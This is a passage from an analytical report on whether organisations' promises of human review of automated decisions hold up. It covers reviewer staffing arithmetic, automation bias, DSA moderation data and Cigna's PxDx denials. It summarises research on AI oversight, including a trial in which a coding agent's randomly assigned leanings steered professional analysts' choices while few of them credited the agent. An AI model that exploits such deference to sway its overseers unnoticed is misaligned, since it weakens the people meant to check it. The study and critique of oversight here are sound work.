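| Minutes per item | Vendor contracts, job advertisements with daily targets, court filings | A target may differ from the time reviewers actually take |
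| Reviewers and productive hours | Transparency reports, contracts, shift patterns in job advertisements | Total staff is larger than the number on shift |

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to report how many moderators they have for each language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a standard form for these reports and requires platforms to count moderators in full-time equivalents. Platforms must also report the number of measures they took with and without automation, and the median time they took to decide complaints. Moderators who speak several languages are counted under each one, so adding up the languages overstates the total. The form doesn't include how many minutes a moderator spends on an item.

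The formula can give an upper limit for that missing number. Suppose a platform reports 100 full-time moderators and three million measures taken without automation in six months. If each moderator works 105 days of five productive hours, they have about one minute per measure. The real average is probably lower, since moderators also spend time on posts they leave up.

When an input is missing altogether, the solution is to calculate a range. For the invented company, an outsider might guess a flag rate of 1 to 2 percent, 8 to 30 minutes per item and 5 to 6.5 productive hours. The most favourable combination requires 9 reviewers on shift and the least favourable requires 80, so six reviewers can't keep the promise. If the company had 30, the range wouldn't show whether that was enough, and the outsider would have to ask for better data.

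### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight an organisation needs and the oversight it achieves. The paper is about AI companies that use AI to do their own research, but the idea applies to any promise of review. The invented company needs 120 hours of review a day and has reviewers for 30, so its gap is at least 90 hours a day, and larger if the reviewers spend part of those 30 hours on something else.

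Chan and colleagues distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight achieved, because a company may have the staff and still skip the review to save time or money. Hiring 54 people therefore closes the gap only if they review the flags. To measure the oversight achieved, Chan and colleagues propose software that records how much time researchers spend checking AI output. They also propose looking back at samples of AI-generated work to compare how many defects turned up under different levels of review. The second measure is more informative but harder to interpret, because if a company sends its riskiest work to its most careful reviewers, that work may still contain the most defects.

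People can also disagree about how much oversight is needed, since review costs money and slows work down. The authors avoid this dispute by tracking changes in the need for oversight without setting how much is needed overall. The question is easier when a company promises to review every flag, because the company has already said how much review it must do.

### Counting review as a cost of the system

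The need for review also depends on which AI system an organisation buys. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a paper from the AI data and testing company Scale AI, argue that anyone who reports a system's reliability should also report how much human review it takes to achieve it. Their framework, READY, sends a case to a person when the AI system's stated confidence falls below a threshold. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

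Reliability = share accepted automatically × accuracy on those cases + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. They used half the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to check whether the combination of system and reviewer reliably got at least 76 percent right. On their own, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. But meeting the target required people to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to when it was wrong. An organisation with 1,000 such cases a day and 12 minutes per review would need 16 reviewers on shift with GPT-5.4 and 12 with Sonnet 5.

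The exact percentages deserve some caution because some systems state their confidence in only a few distinct values, which leaves few usable thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed almost twice as much review as MiniMax-M3 because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by a wide margin. Yet the two were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Comparing systems at several targets is fairer than comparing them at one.

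The larger weakness is that no person reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of them right, so no amount of review could have raised reliability above 90 percent. They also calculated the minimum reviewer accuracy each system would need to keep its result, which was about 68 percent for Sonnet 5 and about 81 percent for GPT-5.4. A team with three minutes to review a file that needs twelve might well fall short of 81 percent.

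## What reviewers catch when they are hurried or trust the machine

The invented company's six reviewers could clear 600 flags a day only by working four times as fast, cutting each review from twelve minutes to three. Sokolovskaya and colleagues tested a smaller speedup in *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (2015). They had five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, and the average rate of major misses rose from 10 percent at normal speed to 26.6 percent at about twice that speed. Five readers are too few for a precise estimate, and reading scans differs from reviewing transcripts.

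Hiring more reviewers would remove the hurry, but reviewers with plenty of time still miss errors because they overlook things that rarely occur and tend to go along with the machine.

### Rare errors and repeated alerts

People search poorly when what they are looking for is rare, as in the earlier example, where only four of 404 flags are bad. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005). The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did, partly because they gave up looking sooner. If the company's reviewers did as badly, they would dismiss about one bad session a day that the monitor had already flagged. Reading a transcript takes minutes, while searching an image takes seconds, so the exact figure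 may not carry over.

More reliable AI makes errors even rarer, and a reviewer who finds one error a year has little reason to read the next file closely. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate overseers as systems improve.

Medicine has a related problem called alert fatigue, in which clinicians ignore warnings because they get so many. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) covers three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats, but the number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Some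 of the reminders were probably not worth following, so ignoring them wasn't always a mistake. Even so, a company with tired reviewers should check how many of its flags are duplicates before assuming that a lighter caseload will help.

### Going along with the machine

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. People may fail to act because the system gave no alert, or they may follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. A reviewer who reads only flagged sessions risks the first error, and one who starts from the AI monitor's verdict risks the second.

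*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system. As the researchers lowered the system's reliability in steps from 90 percent to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58 percent. The system was always wrong at the end, so they must have overruled it more often than not, but far from reliably. Only 12.5 percent of the physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5 percent said so when asked directly.

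A popular remedy, having people form their own view before they see the machine's answer, did not help in this trial. In the last stage, physicians who formed their own view first got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Giving up on the remedy would be premature, because the trial covered one diagnostic skill, 38 percent of the participants were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so abruptly.

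Experts also defer to AI on questions that have no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work with the company's coding agent. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the analysts spent about an hour estimating the effects of an advice programme for farms and then recommended whether to expand or end it. They made four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options. A coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

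The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, when chance would have given 50 percent. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other side. The agent's randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. But the choices of method had already shaped much of that recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on those choices alone predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations.

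Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial measures deference rather than missed errors. Its analysis plan was also registered only after the first 17 participants had started. The most useful finding for anyone checking a promise of review is that 77 percent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they later justified their choices, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

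Professional experience doesn't make people's accounts of what influenced their judgment more reliable. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it. An auditor who asks reviewers whether they think for themselves will therefore learn little from the answer.

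### Do explanations help?

A field experiment led from Harvard Business School gives reason to doubt that written explanations help reviewers interpret an AI system's output. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) recruited 72 experts and 156 volunteers to screen 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

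Evaluators who saw GPT-4's recommendations, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those working alone. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a factual criterion, adding a rationale made no difference to how often evaluators followed the recommendation. When the criterion was a matter of opinion, they followed it 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts were no more resistant to the AI's influence than the volunteers were.

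The two versions of the study differ on whether AI recommendations with explanations improved decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper covering 3,002 decisions, reports that both AI groups outperformed people working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only the recommendations without explanations improved quality. The explanations led evaluators to reject more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced, though the panel could also be wrong about untested ideas. In both versions, explanations made people more likely to follow the AI but did not make their decisions better than recommendations alone did.

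Other experiments had similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, 2026) found that explanations increased reliance on the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that users looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They did not accept more of the advice, though, so less checking doesn't always lead to more agreement.

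Some studies have also found that explanations help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that they raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 percent, although the paper warns against concluding that people had become better at telling good advice from bad. The gains were larger in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools. Participants who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5 percent of its errors, while those who also saw its explanation corrected 47.5 percent, still missing more than half.

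In another experiment by the same researchers, people caught 16.2 percent of errors with an explanation and 37.5 percent with only the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be right. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) notes that the differences between the forms of support were not quite statistically significant in a revised analysis. The blog suggests that explanations help if the reader can check them. That would account for the LSAT result, since an exam question contains everything needed to test the argument, whereas a competition entry doesn't contain proof that the idea will work.

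### Green's case against oversight requirements

Green uses this kind of research to argue that none of three policy approaches to human oversight of government algorithms gives reliable protection. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other documents he surveyed, twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

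Nominal review opens a loophole in restrictions on solely automated decisions. Green also cites evidence that officials often use discretion badly when they do have it. When algorithms recommended releasing defendants before trial, US judges frequently overrode them. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were.

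Policies that demand meaningful oversight call for reviewers who have the power to disagree with the algorithm, who understand it and who weigh all the relevant information. Green objects that most officials in high-stakes settings already have that power, that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

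Green also objects that requiring human oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided that they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would supposedly have imposed it without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it changes no sentences, and raises all of the court's concerns if it does. The requirement can also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although his department had chosen the software.

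Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before using an algorithm. This is reasonable, but his claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the official cannot look up the right answer. A reviewer can, however, check directly whether an AI agent deleted a customer's files. Green's objection about legitimacy is also weaker where review does catch errors.

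### When review improves decisions

Green himself mentions one exception. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors of an algorithm that scored reports of neglect and abuse. The evaluation he cites, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), examined a period when a technical fault produced wrong scores for some calls. The staff also had the family's records and the caller's account, so they could form a judgement without the score.

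The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In another on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

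This is probably because people who are good at a task can tell when to overrule the machine. That is a problem for promises of human review, because a system that outperforms its reviewers may become less accurate on average if they can change its results. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and a reviewer who lowers average accuracy can still be worth having if she catches a few disastrous errors that the machine cannot recognise.

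Organisations can make review more likely to help by sending people the cases in which the AI is least confident, as Chatrath and colleagues did in their model, because a person is more likely to know better than the AI in those cases. This can't help with mistakes the AI makes confidently, because they never reach a reviewer.

The value of a review also depends on whether the reviewer has information the machine lacks. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports an MIT finding that decisions can get worse when people mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. A loan officer who reads the same file as the software and reaches the same conclusion has added less confirmation than she may think. She could add more by calling the applicant.

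### What a reviewer needs

Real review depends on five conditions: time, information, competence, authority, and no penalty for disagreeing.

Reviewers need enough time for difficult cases as well as average ones. If a reviewer with a daily target spends forty minutes on a complicated file, she has less time for the others. She also needs the original evidence, not only the machine's summary. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators who clicked around more when the AI recommended failing an entry on factual grounds were more likely to override it. Looking closer may have made them sceptical, or they may have looked closer because they were already sceptical.

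Competence means being good at the particular task with the particular tool, which seniority doesn't guarantee. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. An organisation should therefore measure how well its reviewers perform with the AI they use, rather than infer it from their qualifications.

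Authority to override the AI is the easiest condition to write into a policy, but it does little if reviewers lose something by using it. Managers in some Polish employment offices forbade overrides that the rules allowed. Pay can have a subtler effect by changing what reviewers choose to look at. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants acted as lenders and could see an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

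Paperwork can act as a penalty too. If accepting the machine's output takes one click and rejecting it requires a written justification, a reviewer with a daily target loses time whenever she reports an error.

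## The record in content moderation

Among organisations that promise human review, large online platforms publish the most figures that can be compared with their promises. Since July 2025, their half-yearly reports under the Digital Services Act have had to follow a common format, but the companies still supply the numbers themselves.

### Moderators and machines

TikTok leaves most removals to software and publishes the percentage. Social Media Today, a trade news site, reports that the company removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

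If each moderator works 105 days of five productive hours in six months, as in the earlier example, TikTok's team has about 118 million working minutes. That would allow 68 seconds for each of the 104 million removals, or 19 minutes for each of the six million that involved a person. The real average for those six million must be far lower, because moderators also handle appeals and watch videos that they decide to leave up. A team this size could not properly examine every removal, but TikTok discloses that people don't review them all, so the shortfall is not evidence of a broken promise.

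Meta's use of automation varies widely by type of violation. According to its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81 percent of them automatically. Software handled 99 percent of spam removals, but only 15 percent of those for bullying and 11 percent of those for violence and incitement. Meta listed about 7,900 reviewers by language for Facebook and Instagram together. Another 4,600 worldwide handled material such as nudity, which they can review without knowing a particular language. Social Media Today reports that Meta's EU moderation staff has since fallen, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its report for the first half of the year.

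YouTube reported 6,024 moderators for the second half of 2025 without breaking the number down by language or giving any context (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*). In an older report, X said it had 1,275 moderators worldwide, of whom 1,117 worked mainly in English and one mainly in Italian.

| Platform | Period | Moderators | Use of automation |
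|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | First half of 2026 | About 5,900, down from about 7,700 in March | 81 percent of Facebook's removals of ordinary user content (first half of 2025) |
| TikTok | First half of 2026 | 3,738, down from 6,354 in October 2024 | 94.1 percent of removals |
| YouTube | Second half of 2025 | 6,024 with no language given | Much higher in its own report than in the EU's database |
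| X | Older report, April to September | 1,275 worldwide | Almost none according to its entries in the EU's database, which are unreliable |

None of the eight largest social media platforms has moderators for all 24 official EU languages, according to the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati in *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026). X, LinkedIn and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking moderators in the second half of 2025, and TikTok had 11, down from 27 in 2023. Meta reported 2,961 Spanish-speaking moderators, two Latvian speakers and one Maltese speaker, although its Spanish teams also cover countries outside the EU. These headcounts can also be unreliable. After the centre published an earlier study in 2024, Meta corrected its count of Danish speakers for late 2023 from 6 to 25.

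### Notices of illegal content

Meta makes one unusually firm statement in its Facebook report: "All Article 16 DSA notices are processed using manual review." An Article 16 notice is a report that something on the platform is illegal. If several people report the same item, Meta applies its original manual decision to the duplicates.

Facebook received about 654,000 such notices from users in the first half of 2025 and removed or restricted content in response to about 19 percent of them. Meta first checks whether the reported item breaks its own rules and, if not, whether it is illegal. Reviewing the notices would occupy about 210 people full-time if each took ten minutes, and about 620 if each took thirty. Meta had several thousand reviewers, so it could keep this promise. The median time from a notice to Meta's first action was 9.2 hours, which also leaves time for a person to look. But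 an outsider can't rule out nominal review without knowing how long Meta's reviewers spend on each notice.

Snapchat has made a similar promise on a much smaller scale. It says it uses no automated means to review any notice from trusted flaggers, which are organisations that national regulators recognise as experts in illegal content. Snapchat took 407 actions on their notices in the second half of 2025, so a few people could probably do the work.

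When someone reports a Facebook post for breaking the platform's rules, without alleging that it is illegal, Meta does not promise that a person will read the report. Software ranks such reports alongside items it has found itself, by how severe the content is, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Low-ranked reports may wait a long time.

The two Oversight Board cases described earlier, about an Indian public figure and a sexualised Instagram video, show that Meta leaves some such reports unread. Neither case shows a breach of the promise about Article 16 notices, because that promise covers only reports of illegal content in the EU. The cases also don't show how many reports go unread, since they came to light through disputes the Board took up, and it hears very few.

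A separate complaint is that platforms reject too many notices. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati calculates that in the second half of 2025, Facebook took 9 moderation actions for every 100 items that users reported as illegal, compared with 19 at Instagram, 53 at YouTube and 64 at X. Facebook's low rate could mean that its reviewers are careless or that its users report more lawful content. Either explanation is consistent with Meta's statement that a person reviews each notice.

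The rates also depend heavily on whether they count notices or pieces of content. Facebook received about 2,200 notices from trusted flaggers in the half-year and reported 1,116 actions, or roughly one for every two notices, but it took only 3 actions per 100 items reported. The lower rate looks damning because trusted flaggers know the law, but the gap probably arises because one notice can list many items. Comparing platforms therefore requires checking which unit each figure uses.

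### Appeals and reversals

Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms since the Digital Services Act took effect, and the platforms have reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission. Facebook's results for the first half of 2025 varied widely with the kind of complaint.

| Complaint to Facebook | Number | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed my post | 2,253,559 | 35 percent |
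| Facebook closed my account | 3,802,328 | 23 percent |
| Facebook left up a post I reported | 1,942,363 | 10 percent |
| Facebook left up an advertisement or other business content I reported | 306,193 | 0.3 percent |

The percentages are approximate because some of the reversals relate to complaints from earlier periods. The high rates for removed posts and closed accounts suggest that Meta doesn't simply confirm its original decisions, but they don't show that a person made the new ones, since software can also reverse a decision made by software. The rate for business content deserves an auditor's attention because Meta took action after only 803 of 306,193 complaints. This could mean that nearly all of the complaints were unfounded or that hardly anyone looked at them.

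Meta offers users who appeal "another review" but does not say whether a person conducts it. The median complaint on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours to decide. Notices of illegal content, which Meta says people always review, took ten times as long. The difference may exist because software settles many complaints, or because legal questions are harder and go to specialists.

On paper, Meta had enough reviewers to handle the complaints itself. The three largest groups in the table total eight million complaints. Spending five minutes on each would occupy about 1,270 people full-time, roughly a sixth of the reviewers Meta listed by language. Those reviewers also had to make first decisions and cover Instagram, but they might still have had time for the complaints.

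The calculation looks much worse for small languages. Facebook had about 1.1 million users in Latvia and three Latvian-speaking reviewers. If Latvians complained about posts at the average EU rate, they sent Facebook about 17,500 complaints in six months. Spending five minutes on each would take 93 percent of the three reviewers' time, leaving almost none for notices, first decisions or Instagram. By the second half of 2025 Meta had only two Latvian-speaking reviewers, who could have spent five minutes on each of about 72 percent of that many complaints. Some complaints concern pictures that any reviewer can judge, so the Latvian speakers' real load may have been lighter.

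YouTube promises that a human will review each appeal, and it appears to have enough staff to keep the promise. It reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative in the second half of 2025. If users appealed one in ten, roughly the ratio of complaints to removals at Facebook, and each appeal took ten minutes, the work would occupy about 950 of its 6,024 moderators. A creator who suspects that software rejected her appeal therefore can't cite a shortage of moderators as evidence, and would need evidence about the appeal itself, such as a rejection that arrived too quickly for anyone to have watched the video.

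Trujillo and colleagues explain that the common reporting form has platforms report separately on appeals that did not lead to a decision, for example because the user withdrew. A large number of these would give an auditor a reason to ask what happened to them, though it would not prove that the platform closed them without review.

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the centre as one such body, certified under the Digital Services Act to hear disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. From April 2025 to March 2026, the centre received more than 14,000 disputes about suspended accounts, according to the news story *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The platforms provided enough material for a full review in fewer than 150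 of them. In more than 7,300 disputes, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform had sent nothing within 30 days.

These users won without anyone at the centre judging whether they had broken the rules. Meta supplied the disputed content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts. A ruling doesn't bind the platform, so winning may not restore an account. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 491 decisions from such bodies and implemented the outcome in 32 percent of disputes. The centre complains that platforms obstruct outside review, but we can't tell from this whether the platforms' own staff had looked at the accounts before suspending them.

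### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Platforms must also send the EU a "statement of reasons" when they restrict a user's content or account, and the Commission publishes these statements in a database. One entry, *Statement of reason details* (2026), records that TikTok removed some content for harassment and bullying after its own investigation. Platforms have to state whether software found the content and whether software made the decision, so the database could have become the simplest way to check a claim of human review.

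To test how reliable the entries are, Trujillo and colleagues compared all 630 million entries that eight social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found substantial inconsistencies for every platform.

X was the worst case. It marked nearly all of its roughly 218,000 entries as involving no automation, but according to the same entries, it made almost every decision on the day the content was posted. Without automation, someone would have had to report nearly all of these posts, and a moderator would have had to decide on them, before the day ended, which the researchers call implausible.

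The timestamps and labels exposed the problem. The staffing formula would not have, because at ten minutes each, these decisions would have needed only about 70 full-time moderators. X classed almost everything as synthetic media and only a few dozen entries as text, although most people use the platform to post text. This looks more like default values in a form than an attempt to pass off automated decisions as human ones. X's transparency report was among the best of the eight, and the researchers suspect that separate teams produce the report and these entries.

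X also reported taking 20.9 million actions on its own initiative under its terms, but sent the database no entries for them. Someone relying on the database alone would therefore miss most of X's moderation and conclude that people did the rest.

X is more open about automation in its older report, explaining that software acts alone in some cases if it has been accurate in the past. When its automated systems remove child sexual exploitation material, the company immediately reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house that passes such reports to the police. An investigator may therefore be the first person to open the file. X doesn't claim that its staff look first, so this doesn't break a promise of human review.

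Other platforms' entries were inconsistent in different ways:

- Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but did not mark a single database entry as fully automated.
- Pinterest marked 99 percent of its entries as partially automated decisions about content that no software had detected, while reporting very high levels of full automation elsewhere.
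- YouTube reported about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content, but only about 170,000 appeared in the database.
- TikTok was more consistent about automation. It marked 91 percent of its entries as fully automated, and the share in its own report was similar.

Part of the problem is that platforms disagree about what "partially automated" means. A company might use the term for any removal by software that people had trained, or only for removals in which a person confirmed the software's suggestion. Trujillo and colleagues ask the Commission for clearer definitions and automatic checks on the files before publication. They studied the quality of the reporting, not the moderation itself, so a mismatch doesn't prove that no review took place, but it does make an entry marked "not automated" weak evidence of one.

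### Meta's replacement of moderators in 2026

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was introducing more advanced AI systems to moderate its apps. In June the Financial Times reported that Meta wanted AI to do more than 90 percent of the review work for certain content formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that AI already did half of the company's content review. Its headline applies the 90 percent to staff instead of work, and the two shares can differ a great deal. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) describes the plan as sending more requests for human review to large language models.

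The effects became public in November, when Meta employees spoke to the Guardian. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Employees also said that the AI systems misjudge nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. They added that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when acting against violating content and found 10 percent more actual violations. It also said that people can appeal.

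Staff cuts of this size don't necessarily leave reviewers less time per case. If a team loses half its people while AI takes on half of its work, each reviewer has as much time per case as before. If the team loses two-thirds of its people and AI still takes on half of the work, the time per case falls by a third. The cases left for people are also likely to be the difficult ones, which take longer. Meta may also have less to review. The Danish centre cites a finding by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that Meta reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 percent during 2025 after changing its policies.

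Meta's test results are relevant to the complaint about bad decisions, but they are hard to interpret because the quoted reply contains no error rates and Meta tested its own product. For a rough sense of scale, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts enforcement precision, the share of its actions that were correct, at about 91 percent on Facebook at the end of June 2026. If 9 of every 100 actions by human reviewers were wrong, 13 percent fewer mistakes would leave just under 8. That would be a real improvement, but users would still have many wrongful removals to complain about.

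An average can also hide the problem that the employees describe. Meta restored 10.7 percent of the English-language Facebook content that its software acted on in the first half of 2025. The figure was 23.1 percent for Italian, 24.7 percent for Maltese and 5.9 percent for Slovenian. These results predate the new systems, and a low rate may mean that few users complained or that nobody was available to correct the mistakes. Meta could answer the employees more convincingly by publishing its test results for each language.

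Most of the employees' complaints are about the quality of decisions. A wrongful removal is a bad decision whether a person or a machine made it, and a more accurate machine would be a good remedy. The difficulty of reaching anyone at Meta comes closer to a broken promise, because a user who appeals may reasonably expect a person to respond. But Meta says only that users can appeal, without saying that a person will decide the appeal.

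Meta would break an explicit promise if it began sending notices of illegal content to a language model while still saying that it reviews them all manually. This would be true even if the model were more accurate, because Meta promised manual review, not a particular error rate. There is no public evidence that Meta has done this. It must report how many notices it processes by automated means, so such a change should appear in its half-yearly reports if it fills them in correctly.

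## The record in benefits, insurance, employment and banking decisions

Large platforms publish moderation figures because EU law requires it. Insurers, benefits agencies and banks rarely have to publish anything comparable, so most of what we know about their reviewers comes from leaked documents, lawsuits and official inquiries. These sources often reveal more than a transparency report does, but they cover organisations that somebody already suspected.

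### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Under some health plans run by the US insurer Cigna, a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, must decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

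The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It compares each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts a given test or treatment. If the two match, the system can approve payment automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director for denial. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one former Cigna doctor said signing fifty took ten seconds.

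At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent two minutes on each, they would have needed 10,000 hours, enough to occupy about 30 doctors for eight hours a day over the two months.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the number of denials also suggests that reviews were very short. According to an internal scorecard, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

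The short reviews were part of the business case. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay a small claim than to examine it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. On those figures, a full review would have cost more than it saved. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said reviewing each rejection manually would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

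Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that it had created PxDx to pay routine claims faster. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients in California, Cigna says that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offers no other. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

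The defence has some force, because checking whether a diagnosis is on a list takes little time, and a doctor may not need the patient's file if the policy settles the question. But the policy doesn't always settle it. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer who read the file found that it had been necessary. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

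The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected Cigna's argument that it complied with its plans because doctors operated the system. The judge held that a plan requiring a medical director's decision does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. He also let California patients pursue a claim under a state law that allows only qualified health professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary.

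The ruling came early in the case, when the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. He also dismissed part of the case. Cigna produced evidence that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. The company sends a distinctive letter with every PxDx denial and had sent none to these three. All six plaintiffs also failed to identify plan terms entitling them to payment. The patients can therefore argue that Cigna broke its promise about who decides, but they have not shown that it owed them the money.

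No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties asked the court to give the two remaining plaintiffs until 29 October to apply to represent other patients. The trial date was 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

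### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

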